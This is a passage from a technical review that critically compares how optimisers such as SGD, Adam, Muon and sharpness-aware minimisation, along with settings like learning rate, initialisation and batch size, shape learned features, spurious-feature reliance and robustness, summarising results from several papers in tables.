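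The higher effective rank here is a sign of memorisation, since the extra directions did not represent additional useful properties of the input. This is a counterexample to treating effective rank as a measure of feature diversity. The experiment is weaker evidence about Muon itself, because it used spectral descent without momentum and a network with no activation functions.

### Number cycles in a small transformer

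To test full Muon on a non-linear network, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences drawn from the numbers 1 to 8, arranged in a circle. Each sequence moves around the circle in steps of a fixed size. With a step of 3, for example, a sequence starting at 1 continues 4, 7, 2, 5. The researchers trained the network on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested whether it could also continue sequences with a step of −2.

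The SGD network predicted these almost as well as sequences with a step of 2, but the Muon network predicted them poorly. In the SGD network, one of the two attention heads in a layer contributed more than the other, while the Muon network used both more evenly. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that because Muon learns in parallel, it spread related steps over separate heads, so the network did not learn a common rule.

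The results were similar with three or four heads per layer, and with −1 as the unseen step. But Muon also failed to generalise with a single head, so spreading the steps over separate heads cannot fully explain the failure. Networks trained with Adam and AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, also failed on the unseen step, so the failure is not specific to Muon. AdamW did better when Dragutinović and colleagues activated the weights gradually, one head after another, which supports the idea that the order of learning matters. However, the success of this method varied greatly with the learning rate.

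SGD's advantage was also fragile. The basic network used squared error as its loss and had no layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, and no fully connected layers after attention. SGD stopped generalising to the unseen step when Dragutinović and colleagues added either component or switched to the usual cross-entropy loss. It also struggled with smaller heads. The experiment shows that Muon can miss a shared rule that SGD finds, but it is weak evidence about full-size models, because most language models use layer normalisation, fully connected layers and cross-entropy loss. The tuning was uneven too, since the SGD network learned only when its first layer had five times the learning rate of its second, while Muon used one rate for both.

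### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Muon and Adam change the size of the steps along different directions or coordinates. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) instead changes the point at which it computes the gradient. It first takes a step of length ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then applies this gradient to the original weights:

w̃ = w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

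w ← w − η∇L(w̃)

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) was originally designed to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that it also leads networks to learn features more evenly.

As an example of how this could work, suppose an image's score is the sum of an easy feature with value 2 and a hard feature with value 0.5, both with an output weight of 1, and the correct label is +1. The score is then 2.5, and the gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. Because the image is already well classified, it contributes little to further learning.

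When SAM is applied to the output weights with ρ = 0.5, its first step lowers them in proportion to the features, to 0.51 for the easy feature and 0.88 for the hard one. The score falls to 1.47, which raises the image's influence to 0.19. The gradient that reaches each feature depends on both this influence and the feature's output weight, so the training signal becomes 2.2 times as large for the hard feature but only 1.3 times as large for the easy one. SAM therefore gives well-classified images more influence and the weaker feature a larger share of the training signal.

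Springer and colleagues tested both effects on data with a linear feature and a spiral feature, each of which determines the label. With SGD, the network learned the spiral poorly. Each effect alone improved the spiral feature, and together they matched the result of a simplified SAM that changes only the output weights in its first step. On real images, the researchers confirmed that SAM spreads influence more evenly across the training examples, but they could not measure the second effect because the features were not separate in the network.

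They also compared SAM with SGD on four image datasets by decoding each feature on balanced data. The table gives the error for each feature. The harder feature is the one with the higher error under SGD.

| Dataset | Easier feature | SGD | SAM | Harder feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | Digit | 0.1% | 0.1% | Photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Dominoes with clothing | Digit | 5.8% | 0.3% | Clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |
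| Waterbirds | Bird | 11.7% | 7.8% | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Celebrity portraits | Hair colour | 10.9% | 8.7% | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |

SAM's representation was at least as good for every feature, but the gains for the harder feature were modest. On Waterbirds and the clothing images, these gains were small compared with the variation between the four training runs. SAM also had more chances to do well, because Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both methods and also tuned ρ for SAM.

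The SGD result on Dominoes adds to the doubts about the comparison with Adam. Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, all at least ten times the rate that Vasudeva and colleagues used. Although the digit always matched the label in training, the photograph could still be decoded with an average accuracy of 87.3%. Vasudeva and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of only 60.4% for SGD when the digit matched the label 99% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, both because one is an average and because Springer and colleagues used aeroplanes and cars, which are probably easier to tell apart than the cars and trucks in the other study.

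On Waterbirds and the portraits, the spurious feature was the harder one. Waterbirds networks are known to rely on the background, yet the bird was easier to decode in this experiment, perhaps because the networks started from ImageNet weights. SAM improved the representation of both features, so a network trained with it could still rely on the background unless someone retrained the last layer.

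Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in 2023 that SAM leads to low-rank features. This is compatible with better decoding, because a hidden layer can represent each known feature more clearly while using fewer directions overall.

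## Experiments on initialisation, width, learning rate and batch size

Changing a training setting other than the optimiser can affect a network's features as much as replacing SGD with Adam. On the Boolean task, Vasudeva and colleagues compared the two optimisers using four ways of drawing the random starting weights. The table orders these by the size of the weights, where 1 is the usual size for ReLU networks and 0.41 is the PyTorch default. "Core" and "spurious" are the decoded correlations at the lowest training loss that both optimisers reached.

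| Size of starting weights | SGD core | Adam core | SGD spurious | Adam spurious | SGD core, end of training | Adam core, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

Changing only the starting weights shifted SGD's core correlation by up to 0.28, more than Adam's lead in any of the first three rows (0.14, 0.08 and 0.09). In the second and third rows, Adam's lead was only about as large as the spread between SGD runs with different random seeds. Much of the 0.36 lead in the last row, the paper's main result for this task, therefore comes from using a scale of starting weights that works badly for SGD.

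The starting weights do not explain all of Adam's advantage, though. Adam led in every row, its scores hardly depended on the scale, and its lead grew with further training.

Large starting weights would explain SGD's drop in the last row if they made training lazier. The output of a three-layer network without bias terms is about 15 times larger in the last row than in the third. But lazier training does not explain SGD's spurious scores, which are highest in the first row and lowest in the third. With the smallest weights, SGD's hidden layer contained a good deal of both features, while Adam's contained mostly the core feature. SGD's representation was arguably more diverse, though Adam's was better for this task.

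### Rich and lazy training with the same optimiser

The scale of a network's output can also determine whether it learns a general rule. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell whether two vectors were identical. The training vectors came from a fixed set of random "symbols", and the test used only new symbols, so memorising the training symbols would not help. The researchers divided the network's output by γ and made the learning rate proportional to γ². Training is rich at γ = 1 and becomes lazy as γ approaches 0.

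Four hidden units are enough for a fairly good solution. Let s and s′ be the sums of the coordinates of the two vectors. The units compute the positive parts of s + s′, −(s + s′), s − s′ and −(s − s′), and the output layer combines them into

|s + s′| − ρ|s − s′|

If the vectors are identical, the second term is zero and the output is positive. If they are different, the output is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1 and 94% for ρ = 10. A network can therefore solve the task if each hidden unit gives the two vectors either equal or opposite weights, and the units with opposite weights have more influence on the output.

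Networks in the rich regime developed weights of this kind. They reached high accuracy with far fewer training symbols than lazy networks and were unaffected by the length of the vectors. Lazy networks could also learn the task, but needed more symbols when the vectors were longer. Tong and Pehlevan's theory predicts that this number grows at worst with the square of the length, so doubling the length could require up to four times as many symbols.

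Nam and colleagues found the opposite on the digit images with the label written into ten pixels, where the lazy network generalised better. The results probably differ because those images, unlike the vectors, contained an easy cue that failed in the test. Rich training lets hidden units turn towards whatever reduces the training loss fastest, which can be a general rule or a shortcut.

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, compared lazy training with ordinary training. To make training lazy, they multiplied the change in the network's output since the start by 100 and divided the learning rate by 100². Ordinary training is faster, so they compared the networks at points in training where their average training loss was the same.

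The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and grouped the training images by how reliably other networks classify them when those images are left out of their training data. Both regimes learned the easy images first, but this tendency was stronger in ordinary training. With random labels on 15% of the images, the ordinarily trained network also learned from the correctly labelled images for longer before memorising the others, and it reached a lower test loss.

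Favouring easy examples helps when the difficult ones have wrong labels, but it can hurt when the difficult ones reveal a spurious feature. George and colleagues report that ordinary training also prioritises examples that an easy spurious feature classifies correctly. In Waterbirds, these would be the images in which bird and background match. This suggests that lazy training relies less on the background than ordinary training does early on, when the two are compared at the same average loss, but not necessarily at the end of training.

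### Learning rate

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested a range of learning rates on many datasets and networks, and found that higher rates generally reduced reliance on spurious features. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across these rates. In every row but the last, which shows worst-group accuracy, the spurious feature gives no information about the label in the test set.

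| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Network | Learning rates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether a longer string has an odd number of ones | The same for a shorter string | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3% to 85.7% |
| Moon-star | Shape | Position in the image | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 74.3% to 81.2% |
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% to 91.5% |
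| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 85.4% to 95.6% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photograph | Digit | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% to 47.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of image corruption | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2% to 47.8% |
| Celebrity portraits | Gender | Hair colour | Swin transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9% to 48.2% |

MNIST-CIFAR is a version of Dominoes with ten classes. The spurious feature did not match the label in 2.5% of the training examples for Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and in 10% for the other artificial datasets in the table.

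On the artificial datasets, Barsbey and colleagues trained the networks with SGD at a constant learning rate until they classified every training example correctly. Training longer, until the loss was below 0.00001, made little difference to test accuracy on Colored MNIST. Underfitting alone therefore does not explain why the networks with low learning rates did worse.

The size of the effect varied widely. A fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR scored between 35.2% and 35.4% at every learning rate, although its training data had more conflicting images than the other networks' data. The gain on celebrity portraits was only 7 points over a thousandfold range of learning rates. A ResNet-50's scores on Colored MNIST ranged from 24.2% to 93.1% with PSGD, an optimiser that rescales gradients using an estimate of the loss curvature. Results with Adam followed the same pattern as those with SGD.

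A comparison of SGD and Adam at one learning rate each therefore tests only one point on each optimiser's curve. This adds to the doubts about the Dominoes experiments, in which Vasudeva and colleagues trained SGD at the lowest learning rate that Barsbey and colleagues tried with a ResNet-18. Barsbey and colleagues found a 21-point range on MNIST-CIFAR with SGD alone, about as large as the biggest gaps in decoded accuracy between SGD and Adam on Dominoes. The tasks and measures are different, and Vasudeva and colleagues' smaller batches may have partly made up for the low rate, but the learning rate could plausibly account for much of the gap.

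The high learning rate matters mostly at the start of training. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an initial rate of 0.1, which they later reduced to 0.001. About 1,000 steps at the high rate (two passes through the training images) gave nearly the full benefit.

### Other ways to get the same accuracy

Settings other than the learning rate can also have such large effects. Barsbey and colleagues varied other settings one at a time, and the table shows the highest accuracy they reached with each. The lowest accuracy was similar in all the single-setting experiments, at 68% to 73% on Colored MNIST, 85% to 88% on Double MNIST and 24% to 26% on MNIST-CIFAR.

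| Setting varied, ResNet-18 | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 96.4% | 47.5% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 96.6% | 46.2% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 95.7% | 46.4% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 90.3% | 95.9% | 46.1% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 89.7% | 97.1% | 47.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 95.9% | 40.4% |
| Adaptive SAM | 91.0% | 95.8% | 34.1% |
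| High learning rate with varied penalty on squared weights | 94.3% | 97.8% | 48.3% |

Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, and adaptive SAM is a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation. Most of these changes closed nearly the whole gap, so a badly tuned network can look simplicity-biased for many reasons. Barsbey and colleagues argue for the learning rate because it does consistently well on several measures at once, though it does not always give the highest accuracy.

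One of these other measures is how much accuracy a network keeps when the researchers remove between 10% and 90% of its units. For a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, the average share of accuracy kept ranged from 25% to 77% and generally rose with the learning rate. The units in the last hidden layer also became more selective for particular digits. Higher learning rates therefore seem to have produced a representation that contained more of the core feature and needed fewer units. This again suggests that they improved the features more than they increased their number.

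These measures do not include decoded accuracy, so it is unclear whether the networks trained at low learning rates had not learned the core feature or had learned it but gave it too little weight in the output.

Barsbey and colleagues also tested for the effect on ordinary image data, without planted spurious features. They estimated how much each pixel contributed to the prediction and used a separate network to find the background. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on background pixels and were more accurate, and the results on ImageNet were similar. This supports the idea that high learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features in natural data too. The evidence is less direct than that from the planted datasets, because background pixels can contain useful information and parts of the object can be misleading.

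### Confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues propose that high learning rates help by making a network's wrong predictions more confident. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious feature, so it classifies most examples correctly but misclassifies those where the feature conflicts with the label. A high learning rate makes the weights, and therefore the class scores, grow quickly. The logistic loss soon becomes tiny on correctly classified examples but keeps growing on misclassified ones.

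Suppose a spurious feature indicates the wrong class in 25 out of 1,000 examples, and the network always scores the class it indicates higher than the other class by g. At g = 1, these 25 conflicting examples account for 10% of the total loss. At g = 5, they account for 95%, and their share of the gradient with respect to the scores rises from 7% to 79%. Training then mostly corrects mistakes that the spurious feature causes. With a low learning rate, the network can instead memorise the conflicting examples one by one and continue to use the spurious feature for the rest.

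The proofs cover only part of this explanation. The first shows that conflicting examples dominate the loss if the scores grow while the network still follows the spurious feature, but it does not show that a high learning rate causes this. The second shows that the gradient then acts mostly on the part of the network that uses the spurious feature, but it assumes that the part using the core feature has already settled.

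In the experiments, test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting examples during training. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities tend to rise with the learning rate and would be correlated even if the learning rate raised accuracy in some other way.

Focal loss provides a more direct test because it increases the influence of conflicting examples without a higher learning rate. It worked almost as well as a high learning rate on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, but closed only about two-thirds of the gap on MNIST-CIFAR. Adaptive SAM also worked well on the first two datasets, which is harder to explain in the same way because Springer and colleagues found that SAM gives *more* influence to examples that the network already classifies well. There is probably more than one way to reduce reliance on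 an easy cue.

Puli and colleagues suggested in 2023 that high learning rates help by making a network's margins more even. If so, the average losses on matching and conflicting examples should be closer together at high rates. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite in two cases. On Double MNIST, the loss on matching examples was about 1% of the loss on conflicting ones at a low rate, and less than 0.001% at a high rate. On Colored MNIST, the ratio fell only from 0.39% to 0.34%.

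If the explanation based on confident mistakes is right, it also limits what the learning rate can do on Shah and colleagues' Dominoes images, which contain no conflicting examples to learn from. Having some conflicting examples may not be enough either, since even their best-tuned networks relied entirely on the noisy linear coordinate.

### Network size

Barsbey and colleagues report that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in a 2020 paper, by experiment and theory, that overparameterisation can make a network rely more on spurious features. (An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data.) Barsbey and colleagues' own results suggest that the effect of network size depends on the learning rate. The table again gives the lowest and highest accuracy over the learning rates they tried.

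| Network | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.3% to 91.5% | 85.4% to 95.6% | 26.2% to 47.5% | 35.2% to 47.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7% to 86.4% | 42.0% to 95.7% | 23.3% to 34.4% | 36.3% to 45.5% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.6% to 85.3% | 43.1% to 96.1% | 24.9% to 33.5% | 37.8% to 47.2% |

On Double MNIST, the two larger networks did more than 40 points worse than the ResNet-18 at their worst learning rates, but slightly better at their best. An experiment at a single learning rate could therefore have shown either that size is very harmful or that it makes no difference. On Colored MNIST, the larger networks did worse at both ends of the range.

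Barsbey and colleagues conclude that the learning rate matters more in more expressive networks. This fits the results on the two datasets made only of digits, where the larger networks had the same or a wider range of accuracies. On the two datasets with photographs, the larger networks had a narrower range, possibly because the researchers tried a smaller range of learning rates with them.

These comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of width alone. A ResNet-50 is deeper than a ResNet-18 and has a different type of block, and the Wide ResNet-101-2 is deeper and wider than the ResNet-50. Isolating the effect of width would require networks that differ only in width and are scaled so that the wider one does not train more lazily.

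### Training settings and the richness measure

Nam and colleagues measured how several settings affect D, their measure of richness, which is lower when training is richer. All the networks in the table reached at least 99.5% accuracy on their training images.

| Data and network | Setting | Test accuracy | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Learning rate 0.005 | 66.3% | 0.053 |
| | Learning rate 0.05 | 78.3% | 0.025 |
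| | Learning rate 0.2 | 74.5% | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | No weight decay | 93.5% | 0.050 |
| | Weight decay 0.0001 | 94.1% | 0.015 |
| | Weight decay 0.001 | 94.8% | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | No batch normalisation | 21.7% | 0.66 |
| | Batch normalisation | 72.0% | 0.073 |

Richness and accuracy both peaked at the middle learning rate. This is compatible with the results of Barsbey and colleagues, who left out rates at which training diverged or accuracy fell drastically. Nam and colleagues raised the rate until training became unstable, so their highest rate may have been too high for this network.

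At the lowest learning rate, the output depended on more than 100 directions in the last hidden layer. At the two higher rates, it depended on only about 100, the minimum for 100 classes. A higher learning rate also made the network more accurate.

The size of a change in D poorly predicts the change in accuracy. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.05 lowered D by 0.028 and raised accuracy by 12 points. The strongest weight decay lowered D by 0.047 but raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. All six ResNet-18 networks were close to the rich end of the scale, so D may not be very informative about how they differ.

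Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using their mean and spread over a batch, had a much larger effect, moving the VGG-16 from fairly lazy to rich training. The architecture also mattered. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network had a D of 0.48 and a test accuracy of 55.4%, compared with 0.026 and 94.8% for a ResNet-18. The amount of data may matter too. When Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on increasing numbers of CIFAR-10 images, both D and the test error began to fall faster at around 1,000.

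In these experiments, weight decay improved both D and accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it greatly reduced accuracy in Zhang and Bottou's transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. A setting can therefore give the best D and ordinary test accuracy while removing features needed for another task.

### Batch size

In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments with SGD, reducing the batch size improved accuracy almost as much as raising the learning rate. Their batches appear to have ranged from 3 to 100 images. The similarity is unsurprising because both changes make training noisier.

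Some evidence suggests that small batches have the opposite effect on feature use with Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 points from their Gaussian clusters, using either all points at every step or batches of 50. Adam's decision boundary was less bent with the small batches, though still more bent than SGD's. This is a visual comparison in a single setting, but it agrees with the proof that Adam with one example per step can approach the same kind of solution as gradient descent on some datasets.

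The theory of noisy spectral descent predicts that small batches also make Muon favour strong directions. *From Parallel to Sequential* tests this by training DeiT-small, a vision transformer, on ImageNet with batches of 256 to 6,144 images. Larger batches gave the weights a higher effective rank at all three learning rates tested. The effective rank of the product of the query and key weights, which determines how strongly parts of an image attend to one another, rose by about 42% across the range of batch sizes. Validation accuracy tended to fall as batch size and effective rank rose. The two largest batch sizes had only one run per configuration.

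The effect was far smaller in a language model. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a Llama model with 162 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens (words or word fragments), using Muon and three batch sizes.

| Batch size | Total effective rank, fixed learning rate | Total effective rank, learning rate scaled with batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 42,928 |
| 512 | 43,040 | 42,952 |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 43,048 |

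The total rose by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% when the learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size. The 95% confidence intervals are all within ±18, so the increase from the smallest to the largest batch is very unlikely to be chance. But a standard Llama model of this size has about 84 weight matrices in its 12 layers, so an increase of 254 averages about three directions per matrix, out of a possible 768.

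The difference in results isn't explained by the range of batch sizes, which was fourfold in the language experiment and 24-fold in the vision experiment. If the effective rank grew by the same percentage with each doubling to reach the 42% increase, a fourfold increase in batch size would still raise it by about 17%. It may matter more that the experiments measured different quantities. The 42% is for a single type of attention product, while the Llama figure is a total over all linear layers, which could hide larger changes in some of them.

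Fewer training steps may be a simpler explanation for part of the increase. The Llama runs all used the same amount of text, so the model took a quarter as many steps with the largest batches as with the smallest. Random starting weights use many directions, and a network may stay closer to those weights when it takes fewer steps. Scaling up the learning rate partly compensates for the smaller number of steps, and it halved the effect. It also removed almost all of the difference in validation accuracy, leaving 40.79% with the smallest batches and 40.78% with the largest.

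The vision result is large enough that comparisons of effective rank between Muon and another optimiser should use the same batch size and number of steps. The language result supports the predicted direction, but it gives little reason to think that batch size substantially changes how many features a language model learns.

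## Optimisers compared on natural data and in pretrained models

Vasudeva and colleagues also compared SGD and Adam on natural data, using worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and three other standard datasets:

- CelebA contains celebrity portraits. The task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words often, but not always, go with contradiction.
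- CivilComments contains online comments. The task is to detect toxic ones, and the spurious feature is the mention of a gender, race or religion.

The image experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the text experiments used BERT, a pretrained language model. The table gives the mean and spread of four runs, in per cent.

| Dataset | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
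|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 | 85.7 ± 0.3 | 86.3 ± 1.1 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 | 93.7 ± 0.3 | 94.1 ± 1.1 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 0.8 | 81.8 ± 0.2 |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 | 73.0 ± 1.7 | 83.7 ± 1.0 |

On both image datasets, Adam's lead is smaller than the spread across its own runs, so these results do not show a difference between the optimisers. Adam also had more chances to do well, because Vasudeva and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and weight decay for it but took a single setting for SGD from earlier work. Choices other than the optimiser can matter much more. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network until it fitted every training image, and got 60.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. Vasudeva and colleagues instead kept the models with the best worst-group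 accuracy on validation data.

Vasudeva and colleagues present their image results as a challenge to the older view that SGD generalises better than Adam on images. They trace this view to a 2017 paper by Wilson and colleagues. A near tie between the two optimisers on two datasets does not overturn it, but there is no sign in these results that SGD handles a spurious feature better than Adam.

The gaps on text are far too large to be chance, but SGD generally trains transformers poorly. On CivilComments, its average accuracy was also 11 points lower, so the SGD model was worse at the task as a whole, and greater reliance on the spurious feature cannot be the only reason for the gap. MultiNLI is more informative, because the averages differ by only 1.6 points and the worst groups by 12.8. (Vasudeva and colleagues describe the averages as giving each group equal weight. That cannot be true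 of CelebA, where one group at 67.6% and three at 100% would average 91.9%.) Even on MultiNLI, they tried only one learning rate for SGD. A better one might close part of the gap, since the learning rate strongly affected reliance on spurious features in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments.

### Muon on corrupted images and text

Ruan and colleagues compared all three optimisers with much more careful tuning. They trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, on ImageNet, and two GPT-style language models with 124 million and 354 million weights on web text. For each optimiser, they tried 15 learning rates on the ResNet-18, 18 on the language models, and ten on ViT-S, where they also varied the weight decay. They always chose the setting that did best on clean validation data, then trained each network three times, except the larger language model, which they trained once. They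 left SGD out of the language experiments because it does not train such models effectively. "Adam" here means AdamW.

The test images had 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. The test text had typing errors, with letters added, missing, swapped or mistyped. For text, the measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

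| Model | Measure on corrupted data | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Accuracy | 31.9% ± 0.1 | 28.5% ± 0.1 | 32.2% ± 0.2 |
| ViT-S | Accuracy | 49.2% ± 0.1 | 54.1% ± 0.3 | 55.8% ± 0.2 |
| GPT, 124 million | Perplexity | – | 39.7 ± 0.2 | 37.9 ± 0.2 |
| GPT, 354 million | Perplexity | – | 33.6 | 31.9 |

Muon came first with every model. On the ResNet-18, it led SGD by only 0.3 points, and almost all of that lead came from the three kinds of noise; without them it was less than 0.1. On ViT-S, Muon led Adam by 1.4 to 2.2 points in every family of corruptions. SGD beat Adam on the ResNet-18 but not on ViT-S, so the older view about SGD holds here only for the convolutional network.

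### Whether the gain is specific to corrupted data

A network that is more accurate on clean images will usually be more accurate on corrupted ones, even if it is no more robust. Distinguishing better robustness from better overall accuracy requires comparing the gain on corrupted data with the gain on clean data. Ruan and colleagues used clean validation results to choose their settings but did not include those results in their tables.

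Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, trained three networks to recognise three-dimensional objects from sets of points. One network, EGNN, is *equivariant*, meaning its architecture guarantees that rotating or shifting the object changes the network's internal geometry in the same way. The other two, PointNet and DGCNN, are designed so that the order of the points does not matter. Stupariu and Manolache tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each optimiser and trained each network four times.

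| Network | Clean, Adam | Clean, Muon | Corrupted, Adam | Corrupted, Muon | Errors removed, clean | Errors removed, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9% | 82.1% | 65.8% | 70.1% | 22% | 13% |
| PointNet | 84.5% | 87.2% | 72.9% | 75.9% | 17% | 11% |
| DGCNN | 87.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 77.8% | 15% | 10% |

Muon's gain over Adam in percentage points was slightly larger on corrupted data than on clean data for two of the networks and smaller for the third. Measured as a share of Adam's errors, the gain was smaller on corrupted data for all three. Muon's advantage on corrupted objects is therefore about what one would expect from a network that is better at the task in general.

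For language models, the comparison is rough because it has to draw on separate studies, which used different data and training lengths. Nothing in it suggests that Muon helps more when the text contains errors. Muon lowered perplexity on corrupted text by 1.8 in the smaller model of Ruan and colleagues, while the results of *HTMuon* (2026) imply a reduction of about 2.7 on clean text for a GPT-2 model of similar size. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the loss on clean validation text was about 0.07 lower with Muon than with Adam after 10,000 steps, which corresponds to a 7% lower perplexity. The percentage reductions on corrupted text were smaller, at 4.6% and 5.1%.

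### Transfer to new tasks

Ruan and colleagues also froze the vision networks and trained a new linear classifier on the last hidden layer for each of four tasks. Like decoded accuracy, this tests what the representation contains, but for classes the network was never trained to distinguish.

| New task | ResNet-18, Adam | ResNet-18, SGD | ResNet-18, Muon | ViT-S, Adam | ViT-S, SGD | ViT-S, Muon |
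|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 94.5% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Flowers | 82.8% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| Food | 66.7% | 68.7% | 68.9% | 71.6% | 69.2% | 71.9% |
| Cars | 49.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 44.8% | 40.4% | 46.4% |

Muon was first in all eight comparisons, but the results are not independent, because the same few pretrained networks were used for every task. Its lead over the runner-up was clearest on flowers, at 1.1 and 1.3 points. On cars, ViT-S gained 1.7 points with Muon, but the accuracy of the Adam runs had a standard deviation of 2.0. These results are fair evidence that Muon's representations contain a little more information useful for other tasks, but they do not show whether that information comes from additional features or from clearer versions of the same ones.

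Ruan and colleagues tested the language models differently, by fine-tuning all of the models' weights with Adam on three datasets of instructions and answers. The models pretrained with Muon reached lower perplexity on all three, for instance 15.1 against 16.3 for the smaller model on the Alpaca dataset. On two of the datasets, however, the smaller model's differences were about the same size as the spread between runs, or smaller.

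Better results after such fine-tuning may have little to do with features. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) also found that models pretrained at least partly with Muon did better after fine-tuning, averaged over the fine-tuning optimisers. But the paper attributes most of this advantage to the models' lower loss before fine-tuning.

### Margins and effective rank

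To explain the gains on corrupted data, Ruan and colleagues measured margins inside the transformers. They fitted a linear probe to each layer that reproduces the model's final scores from the hidden state, then subtracted the highest wrong score from the correct one. In the last layer of ViT-S, where they used the model's own output layer, the average margin was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. In the larger language model, the average over layers was −3.04 for Muon and −3.07 for Adam. (Negative margins are normal there, because many different words can plausibly come next.)

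These margins are weak evidence of robustness, because doubling all of a network's scores doubles both its margins and the effect of any corruption on the scores, without changing any predictions. It is also unclear whether the margins were measured on corrupted or clean data. The paper's main text describes them as margins on corrupted data, but the figure caption and the appendix refer to clean validation data.

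The other internal measure was the effective rank of the hidden states, averaged over layers.

| Model | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 3.39 | 1.86 | 6.88 |
| GPT, 124 million | – | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT, 354 million | – | 28.3 | 29.7 |

The vision transformer trained with Muon had 3.7 times the effective rank of the one trained with Adam. The ratio was 1.4 for the smaller language model but only 1.05 for the larger one. That last figure comes from a single run of each optimiser, so the gap may not really shrink with model size. If it does, the difference that Ruan and colleagues interpret as greater feature diversity could be small in models of practical size.

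The vision figures also count something narrower than the language figures. For ViT-S, Ruan and colleagues first averaged the hidden states of all images in each class, so the count covers only directions in which the class averages differ. Averaging removes most of the variation within a class, such as differences in an animal's pose. For the language models, they used the hidden state at every token.

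Stupariu and Manolache found higher stable and effective ranks with Muon too, in both the weights and the activations. The difference was largest in EGNN, where Muon roughly doubled the effective rank of the last layer's activations. They do not claim that this caused the higher accuracy. In their molecular experiments, Muon improved predictions for nine of twelve properties of small molecules, often by less than the spread between runs. It was no better than Adam on a dataset of peptides and worse on another molecular dataset, ZINC. They measured ranks only for the object recognition task, where Muon did well, so one cannot tell whether Muon also raises the rank where it does not improve accuracy.

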